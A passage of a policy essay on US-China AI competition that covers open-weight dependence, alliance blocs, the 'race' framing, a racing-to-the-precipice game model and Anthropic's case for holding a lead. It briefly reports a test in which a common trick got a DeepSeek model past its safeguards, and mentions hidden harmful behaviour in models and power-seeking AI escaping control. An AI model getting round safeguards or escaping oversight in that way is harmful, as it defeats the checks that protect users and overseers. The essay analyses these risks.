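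Leicht objects that "good enough" depends on what rivals have. A translation doesn't get worse when someone else buys a better translator, but a bank defending its network may suffer if attackers have a stronger model. The same is true of trading firms and armed forces. The June suspension illustrates the difference between losing one model and losing all of a country's models. Fable 5 scored 60 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, and users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56. If Washington had cut off all American models, the best open-weight alternatives would have been models that scored 44.

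Späth's argument also depends on developers continuing to release strong models openly. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives several reasons why they might stop. Meta kept Muse Spark closed partly because the model had crossed internal safety thresholds, and Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed. Frontier models cost billions to develop, and that money is hard to recover if competitors can download the models. Abecassis and colleagues add that governments may forbid the release of models with dangerous abilities.

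If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, countries could keep using the existing ones for the same work. But a country six months behind the frontier would be about eighteen months behind a year later, which would matter little for routine office work but a great deal for cyber defence.

Ending open-weight releases would not immediately help national developers either. Mistral Large 4 scores below Chinese models that anyone can already download, so Mistral would first have to overtake those. However, a weaker domestic model is already useful for work where a government will not trust a Chinese model, however well it performs. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that a model could contain hidden harmful behaviour and that researchers cannot reliably rule this out.

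### Choosing a side

A country that cannot build a frontier model and does not want to rely on open ones can align itself with a country that has one. The main American offer is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative whose members cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing infrastructure and AI models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in late June, after France initially opposed the idea.

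Brookings sees benefits in joining Pax Silica, above all protection against Chinese pressure on supplies. But members may lose some freedom to work with others. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter describing Pax Silica as a commitment that governments could not combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target seems to have been the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

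The State Department's draft letter doesn't name China, so its wording could also cover a joint European and Asian laboratory. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, and the department did not comment. But even an unsent draft gives governments a reason to hesitate before funding a shared project that would run on American chips.

Brookings proposes that middle powers stay in Pax Silica while building some capacity of their own. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American firms are less established and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. China is a formidable competitor in these areas and had 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Brookings thinks even this narrower effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but EU public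 authorities already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. If they committed part of that spending to shared suppliers in advance, those suppliers could borrow against the orders.

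## Race, arms race and cold war compared

People often use "race", "arms race" and "cold war" for the rivalry between the United States and China, but each term implies something different about it, and evidence that one applies may not show that the others do. If governments have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, for example, that may not mean a new cold war has begun.

### What each term claims

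Calling AI development a race implies that rivals are heading for the same finish line and that coming second is much worse than coming first. Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute both points in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The space race had a clear end, the Moon landing, but they see no such endpoint in AI, and rivals can quickly copy a leader's discoveries. The main exception they consider is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems get better at building AI and a small lead keeps growing. They doubt that this would last, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would run short. If they are wrong, "race" would be a fair description even if nobody knew in advance where the finish line was.

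An arms race is a military build-up in which each side arms because the other does. It has no finish line, so although Britain and Germany competed to build battleships until the First World War, neither could have built enough to end the contest for good. Calling AI competition an arms race implies that the US and Chinese governments are both building up military AI and that each would do less if the other did.

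*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that competition in AI is an arms race. It cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who points out that military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth typical of arms races. Two countries may also modernise their forces in parallel, each for its own reasons. The distinction matters because arms races between existing rivals have been associated with a markedly higher chance of war, although they do not reliably cause it.

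A cold war is broader than an arms race. Two hostile powers avoid fighting each other directly, but each has a bloc of allies and an economy largely separate from the other's. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired. It finds that the phrase, unlike "race" or "competition", presents the other state as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. Chinese officials reject the idea of a new cold war, but accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality" when it restricts their access to technology.

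### Several contests at once

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and fellow of the Asia Society, distinguishes four types of contest. A simple race has a fixed goal and one winner, while an arms race relies on secrecy and on denying technology to the rival. An innovation race has many rounds and can have many winners. A platform race never ends, and each competitor's success depends on how many people build on its technology. He thinks the United States concentrates on the simple race and the arms race, and China on the innovation and platform races.

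The categories are useful, but real contests are hard to assign to just one of them. Graylin wants Washington to take the space race as its model because it produced innovations such as GPS that benefited the whole economy. Arbel and Tokson use the space race as their example of a contest with a finish line. Both are right, since it had one winner and many beneficiaries. Graylin also argues that benchmark leads change hands monthly and give no lasting advantage. That is less true of general capability, where OpenAI has set most of the records on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4.

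In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs), Colin Kahl divides the competition between the United States and China into contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology and standards that other countries use, and the integration of AI into machines such as robots and weapons. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with each country ahead in some of these areas. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations.

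The claim that only a few firms can innovate at the frontier is about the best models. Kahl argues that a lead in one area does not automatically carry over to others. People who expect AI to transform research and engineering would disagree, because a good enough model could help its owner design better chips and robots too. Much of the dispute over whether there is one race or several is about how much a lead in models helps in other areas.

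### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe. The other state responds in kind, and both end up less secure, even if neither wanted a conflict.

AI is prone to this because the same model can often defend and attack. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to more than 50 large organisations to find and fix holes in their software. But a model that finds a hole can also help someone break in, and a foreign government can't be sure which use will prevail. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) considers Chinese fear of the American lead rational. He suggests that Beijing might act before the lead grows, for example by asserting control over Taiwan's trade, which would give it control over the chipmaker TSMC. This is conjecture about what Chinese leaders might think.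 Ferguson also observes that press reports almost certainly exaggerate how much AI contributed to American operations in Iran, but still frighten America's adversaries.

Fear of coming second can drive a race even when both sides expect it to be dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms both sides equally, whoever causes it. The catastrophe therefore doesn't affect a side's choice between building first and letting its rival build first, which depends only on the disadvantage of being second. This reasoning holds only if each side expects the other to go ahead anyway.

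Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race helps to create that expectation, because each country reads the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. Verity Harding makes a similar point in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy. In the same collection, the military historian Lawrence Freedman stresses that domestic pressures can drive such contests as much as real strategic need. If he is right about AI, reassuring the rival would slow the race only a little.

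Whether reassurance can work depends on what each side gains from restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each player does better by competing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, and each prefers to hunt the stag if the other helps. Trust is enough to solve a stag hunt, but not a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Graylin sees commercial competition in AI as a repeated stag hunt and security competition as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He compares the United States to a hunter chasing the stag of superintelligence alone. The comparison is strained because the United States might well build superintelligence without Chinese help, though both countries would have to cooperate to ensure that nobody builds it unsafely.

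### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition can lead developers to give up safety. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which can take any value from 0 to μ with equal likelihood, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

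score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The variable μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. When μ is small, a weak team can easily win by cutting precautions.

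Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

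s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If each team knows only its own capability x, weaker teams take more risks:

s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore afford precautions up to the point where the two are equal:

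s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity at 0.5, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. When everyone knows everything and μ is at least as large as e, it is:

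risk = 1 − μ ÷ (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (e(n + 1)μⁿ)

With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, this comes to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%. The table gives the risk for other cases with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

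More enmity makes disaster more likely because teams will risk more to stop a rival from winning. More teams usually make it more likely too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

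Less intuitively, teams are safest when they know nothing about the standings, because none can tell that it is behind or that a rival is close. When every team knows the standings, a narrow lead pushes the leader to cut precautions.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a race game made unsafe choices in response to rivals and to falling behind. Their general appetite for risk did not explain these choices, though they were more careful when the risk to themselves was high. It is uncertain how far this applies to companies and governments.

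### Firms inside two states

In the 2013 model, having fewer competitors usually lowers the risk. If μ = 2, e = 1 and no firm knows any firm's capability, including its own, the risk is zero with only the two firms at the front, 71% with the seven firms within six months of the front, and 82% with the eleven within twelve months. The risk therefore depends on whether firms some months behind have a real chance of winning.

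Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But if each country merged its firms into a national champion, hostility might grow enough to outweigh the benefit of having fewer competitors. For example, when everyone knows everyone's capability and μ = 2, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 32% risk, while two teams with an enmity of 1 face 42%.

Several of the model's assumptions also fit the United States and China badly. In the model, all teams are equally hostile to one another, whereas an American laboratory may mind losing to a Chinese firm more than to an American one. Governments can impose a common rule on their own firms but not on foreign ones. The model also assumes that teams' capabilities are independent, but Chinese firms have less compute and learn from American AI models, so an American firm that speeds up may help the firms behind it.

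The most important simplification may be that the contest happens once and has a single winner. In newer models, firms keep adjusting their speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and find that low risk leads to perpetual racing while high risk rules it out. They also find that firms have more trouble holding back together when they can hide their capabilities. Information helps here because a firm in a continuing contest can slow down on the condition that its rival does too, and it needs information to check. The 2013 result that information is dangerous comes from a one-time contest, where knowing that a rival is close just adds pressure.

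Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that could each cause a catastrophe for all. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The 18 months and the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the numbers are illustrative. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder, as in most cases of the 2013 model. But if they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow down. Real publication is slower and less complete, but fast followers still reduce the reward for being first.

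Hostility could be worse between states than between firms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the 2013 model, their enmity would be close to 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar quantity, W, for the winner's advantage. A state that loses a race safely gets 1 − W, so it has less to fear from losing when W is small. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That depends on each side trusting the other to act sensibly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that doubts about rivals' rationality can make ruinous racing possible in every equilibrium.

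### How well the Cold War comparison fits

Ferguson compares the American lead in AI with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He admits the analogy is imperfect. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, while the atomic monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union had no bomb during that time, whereas China has models that can do much of what American ones do. Ferguson wants a new détente based on AI arms control, so someone can accept his comparison and still oppose an all-out race.

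Private companies have a much larger role in AI than they had in the nuclear competition. Governments ordered the Cold War weapons that contractors built, whereas AI firms choose their own projects and sell mainly to businesses and consumers. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a US think tank, considers AI largely a business competition. Graylin says Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they coordinate, and that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. But both governments intervene. Beijing has pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips, and Washington's June directive led Anthropic to suspend two models.

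AI has far more widespread civilian uses than nuclear technology. According to He and Heeks, defenders of the cold war framing see this as a reason to treat AI as a security matter, since the technology is everywhere and hard to contain. But it is also a reason to doubt the comparison, because a government that controlled AI as tightly as warheads would damage much of its own economy.

AI competition also has no obvious unit to count. During the Cold War each side could count missiles and bombers, though American officials still believed in a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist. The closest equivalent in AI is the stock of chips, but estimates of China's supply are very uncertain. Even an exact figure would not show whether the chips were used to train a military system or to select advertisements. Lewis warns in his CEPA article that selectively chosen statistics can support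 almost any story about who is ahead.

The economic comparison with the cold war is weak today but may become stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, whereas Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia chips and American chipmakers need Chinese minerals. Both governments are trying to reduce this dependence. BCG reports that China requires state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and that ByteDance has not been allowed to deploy high-end American chips even as Washington has permitted more exports. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, but trained it at least partly on Nvidia's.

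### Whether blocs are forming

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, looked for blocs among researchers, using nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Raw counts of joint papers mostly reflect a country's size. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but those made up about 5% of Italy's international papers and 15% of Tunisia's. The study therefore compares the actual number of joint papers with the number expected if countries kept their overall levels of collaboration but chose partners at random:

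z = (actual number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation

A score above 2 counts as an unusually strong tie. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17. The two countries wrote more papers together than in 2000, but fell further and further below the expected number.

Other countries did not divide neatly between the United States and China. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. South Korea, Taiwan, India, Poland and Singapore moved towards China and away from the United States, even though South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support. Despite this trend, India still had an unusually strong tie with the United States at the end of the period.

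Gallo and colleagues conclude that AI research is polarising, with some countries connecting the two poles. Their evidence fits two centres of research better than two closed blocs. But their data on research collaboration end before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and published papers reveal little about what frontier laboratories keep secret.

BCG has more recent evidence on the technology itself, which it divides into four layers: applications, models, the cloud services that host the models, and chips. Companies operating in the United States and China can now hardly combine layers from both countries. Apple, for instance, works with Alibaba on its AI features in China and with OpenAI elsewhere. Software written for Nvidia's chips must also be substantially rewritten to run on Huawei's. Open-weight models can still move between the two systems,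 though BCG expects developers to increasingly tailor them to their own country's hardware.

Outside the United States and China, companies can still combine American and Chinese technology at a manageable cost. BCG expects political pressure to make this harder. That is plausible, but BCG's clearest examples of separation come from inside the two countries, and it sells advice to companies worried about having to choose. Some governments have also not chosen a side. India is the second-largest market for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also works with the European Union on governance, with the United Arab Emirates on compute and, to a lesser degree, with China through the BRICS group of emerging economies.

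## The argument that concentration is a reason to race

Many American officials and AI executives see the small number of frontier developers as a reason to race. Their argument has four premises:

1. Only a few American and Chinese firms can innovate at the frontier.
2. The country that leads gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. China is trying to take the lead.
4. If the United States slows down, China will not.

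They conclude that the United States should move fast and hold China back.

Politicians in both parties accept at least part of this argument. Arbel and Tokson quote the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by out-innovating it and opposes European-style rules. They also quote the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind "everywhere". Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States must not lose the "AI arms race".

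Premise 1 matters to the argument because it makes holding China back look worthwhile. If ten countries had firms at the frontier, restraining one would achieve little. The premise is roughly right today if the frontier includes firms several months behind the best. Under a stricter definition, every frontier firm is American, so the argument is about keeping a lead the United States already has.

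### The case for racing

The most careful version of this argument is *2028*, which the AI company Anthropic published on 14 May 2026. It describes two ways the competition could turn out by 2028, when Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. Anthropic uses the term to mean something like a country of geniuses in a data centre.

In the first scenario, Washington has stopped Chinese firms from smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, made distillation harder, and promoted American AI to other countries. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the abilities of models that American laboratories release in 2028. In the second scenario, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and wins customers abroad with cheap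 models that run on older chips.

Anthropic gives several reasons to prefer the first scenario. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how much they could do, and AI could remove that limit. A state could also put a new military capability into use within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to its hacking abilities. To show how powerful Mythos is, Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, who had access to it, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

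Safety is part of the case too. Anthropic fears that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also considers Chinese laboratories less careful. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a CAISI test, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

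Anthropic sees a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and each country's political stability while AI changes its economy. It considers capability the most important, and it explicitly rejects the idea of a finish line. The objection that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing therefore does not apply to Anthropic's version of the argument.

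It does affect the Trump administration's version. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance", and later compares this to the space race. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan therefore calls for removing regulatory barriers. Vice President Vance stated premise 4 more dramatically, worrying that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

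The two versions differ on what the leader wins. Anthropic thinks the best models will help build even better ones. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, according to Transformer. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) as a distraction. Sacks therefore preferred Chinese AI systems to run on American chips, while Anthropic wants to keep those chips away from them. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, David Feith sides with Anthropic and calls compute China's "principal chokepoint".

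### Whether a lead would last

If the goal is a large ecosystem, a leader keeps it only if customers find it hard to switch. Arbel and Tokson see few signs of this in AI models. Unlike a social network, a chatbot does not become more useful as more people join, and customers can move to a cheaper or better model. Switching chips is harder, since software written for Nvidia's chips needs substantial rewriting for Huawei's. Sacks's argument is therefore stronger for hardware than for models.

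Leaders in AI have lost their position before. Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest chip circuits. But those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, while AI methods spread quickly.

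Anthropic replies that compute is the part that does not spread. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which let it do more with the same chips. AI that does research would speed up this loop, because a laboratory could use its chips to run more AI researchers.

A simple example shows what this could do to a lead. Suppose the follower is seven months behind, and call the progress that each side now makes in a month one step. In month 0, the leader's AI becomes good enough to triple the pace of its research. The follower reaches the same level in month 7, when the leader is already 21 steps further on. What happens next depends on how much the follower's own AI speeds up its research:

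| The follower's pace after month 7 | Gap in month 7 | Gap in month 19 | Lag in month 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, like the leader's | 21 steps | 21 steps | 7 months |
| Doubles | 21 steps | 33 steps | 11 months |
| Stays the same | 21 steps | 45 steps | 15 months |

In the first row, the follower still reaches every milestone seven months after the leader, but each month now brings three times as much progress. On Epoch AI's index, where the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, a gap of about eight points would become about 25. A steady lag in months could therefore look reassuring even as the difference in ability grew. In the other rows, the lag also grows, and continues to grow as long as the leader improves faster than the follower.

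The tripling is a hypothetical figure, and the real speed-up could be much smaller or larger. Anthropic says that frontier models increasingly do AI research, but its paper does not measure how much faster this makes progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But this forecast is about a later stage of AI, and it does not cover whether one country would keep the benefit to itself.

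A shortage of chips could put a Chinese laboratory in the second or third row, because AI researchers run on chips. But a follower can also use the leader's tools, and Anthropic itself reports that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their research. Selling access to its best AI researcher brings a company revenue to pay for more chips, but it also shares part of the advantage with rivals. And if self-improvement has diminishing returns, as Arbel and Tokson expect, the leader would slow down before its rivals and the gap would shrink.

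Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, raises a more basic objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through their economies over decades (diffusion), and less by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained enough engineers to spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries.

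If the same is true of AI, a lead of some months in models will not decide much. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, disputes seven assumptions behind Anthropic's paper, beginning with the idea that the next two years will settle the contest. Ding points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a similar piece in January 2025, in which he expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. The claim that little time is left to act becomes less convincing each time someone renews it, even though a forecast can slip by a year or two and still be roughly right.

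Anthropic's second scenario partly supports Ding. In it, Chinese models are a few months behind, about where they are now, but the balance of power still moves towards China because China puts its models to use faster. CSET thinks China is already ahead of the United States in spreading AI through its society. If so, the United States could keep its lead in models and still lose much of the benefit.

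AI could break Ding's historical pattern if it made invention much faster or needed few skilled people to put it to use. The Firefox example shows that one organisation can benefit within weeks. But a team that already writes software can adopt AI more easily than a hospital or an army, and new weapons and medicines still need testing and production. A lead in models is useful while it lasts, particularly in hacking. Whether the lead would become permanent depends on a speed-up that Anthropic has not measured.

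### What China is trying to do

China has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when its government set that goal for 2030. In that sense premise 3 is true. It is much less certain that China is trying to be first to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, thinks that concentration is not a reason to race. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He argues in an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that a race needs at least two competitors who want to win, and that the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West.

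Chinese policy documents support him. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population by spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for general AI but does not commit to any method. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that a country spreads rather than wins in a race.

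In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributes this partly to government policy and partly to the industry's constraints, above all its shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly says in the Transformer article that Chinese firms have less reason to bet everything on building the largest possible model, because they have fewer chips but a strong industrial base.

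China's spending is harder to interpret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that the government has announced a one-trillion-yuan investment (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics. But it has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. Z.ai has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. These figures show that Chinese firms are not making the same bet as American ones, but not whether that is because they don't want to or can't afford to.

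Statements from several Chinese firms suggest that they want to compete at the frontier. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and Chan mentioned two of these firms in his testimony to Congress. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions, which suggests that they would use more chips if they could get them. CSET also disputes the popular contrast between an America obsessed with AGI and a practical China, arguing that China is still pursuing general AI while it spreads the AI it has.

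Some Chinese scientists want to reach general AI by a different route. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that larger language models will produce it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computer science's leading prize, the Turing Award, believe that general AI needs a body that can act on the physical world. An American observer who counts only giant data centres would miss this work.

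Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese firms. The firms' aims matter because the American pursuit of AGI is also largely the work of private companies, and it would be inconsistent to count companies' aims in one country and only official plans in the other. Still, Beijing's behaviour is hard to reconcile with a sprint to AGI, and it seems to value independence from American suppliers more than speed. It has kept ByteDance from deploying high-end American chips that Washington was willing to sell. A government that expected the next two years to decide everything would probably have taken every chip it could get.

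This creates a problem for the argument, because premises 2 and 3 are each most plausible under a different meaning of "the lead". A lasting advantage is most likely to come from having the most capable models, if those models speed up research. But the best evidence about Beijing's aims concerns using AI throughout the economy. A supporter of racing can reply that intentions are secondary, because a government with models six months behind the best would soon have dangerous capabilities whether or not it had set out to build superintelligence. That is a fair reply, but it replaces the claim that China is racing with the weaker claim that China is close behind and could misuse what it has.

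### Who promoted the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies spread the narrative because it helped them. The evidence that they spread it is good. Transformer's article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues, so the two are not independent sources, but many of the examples are on the public record.

Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and said his company would need billions of public dollars to match it, according to a New Yorker report that the article cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Defence suppliers made similar appeals. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence contract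 in 2022.

Others cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of every policy it proposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that OpenAI has used the same argument against copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support.

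The idea has also spread well beyond companies that profit from it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race.

None of this shows that the argument is wrong, since a person can have a selfish reason to say something true. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "going to win" the AI race, partly because of American export restrictions, then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". Nolan (2025) points out in *Is China about to win the AI race?* that Huang may have had a vested interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants those sales stopped. If a financial motive were enough to refute a claim, it would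 refute both companies' claims, although they draw opposite conclusions about chips.

The other side's motives would count too. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials call export controls useless because they want them lifted. Transformer's article discloses that the publication's main funder, a foundation, also paid for research centres and fellowships that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy.

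A motive is still a reason to check a claim more carefully, particularly when the speaker has evidence that nobody else can see, as with Altman's warning about a secret Chinese project. Outsiders can, however, estimate China's share of the world's compute, whatever Nvidia or Anthropic would like it to be. The research on lobbying also explains why wide agreement in Washington is weak evidence for the race. If many officials heard the idea from the same few companies, their agreement adds little to what those companies said.

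### Whether China would carry on

The argument for racing is weaker to the extent that China's progress depends on America's, because an American slowdown would then slow China too. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by distilling American models. If that is true, fewer new American models would leave them with less to copy. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that faster American progress means China gets comparable systems sooner.

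Chinese laboratories would not stop, however. They would first catch up with the models that American firms had already released, then have to make their own discoveries with less compute. Premise 4 is therefore partly right. China would probably continue more slowly, and the American lead would shrink or disappear in the meantime. Advocates of racing fear this outcome, but it is less alarming than a rival continuing at full speed.

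China's leaders might also choose to slow down if the United States did. Critics of the race framing think the framing makes this less likely. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

There is some evidence for this, though much of it is anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. In Washington, critics accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he discussed international rules on a panel with two Chinese scientists.

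But American politicians and executives have talked about a race for most of a decade, and the Chinese government still has no visible crash programme for AGI. So far the talk has changed American policy more than Chinese policy. It could still have a delayed effect, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns, if Beijing comes to believe Washington is about to gain a decisive advantage.

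Even if the framing created a race, premise 4 would then be true. A government that finds its rival racing cannot make it stop by pointing out who started it. The race's origin would change the remedy, though, since reassurance could slow a rival that races out of fear but not one determined to lead regardless.

### The missing premise

Besides these four premises, the argument needs a fifth, that falling behind is more dangerous than rushing. Many people who expect AI to be powerful enough to make premise 2 true also think it could escape human control, which would harm the winner as much as the loser. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought AI that seeks power for itself was at least as likely as not to appear by 2043.

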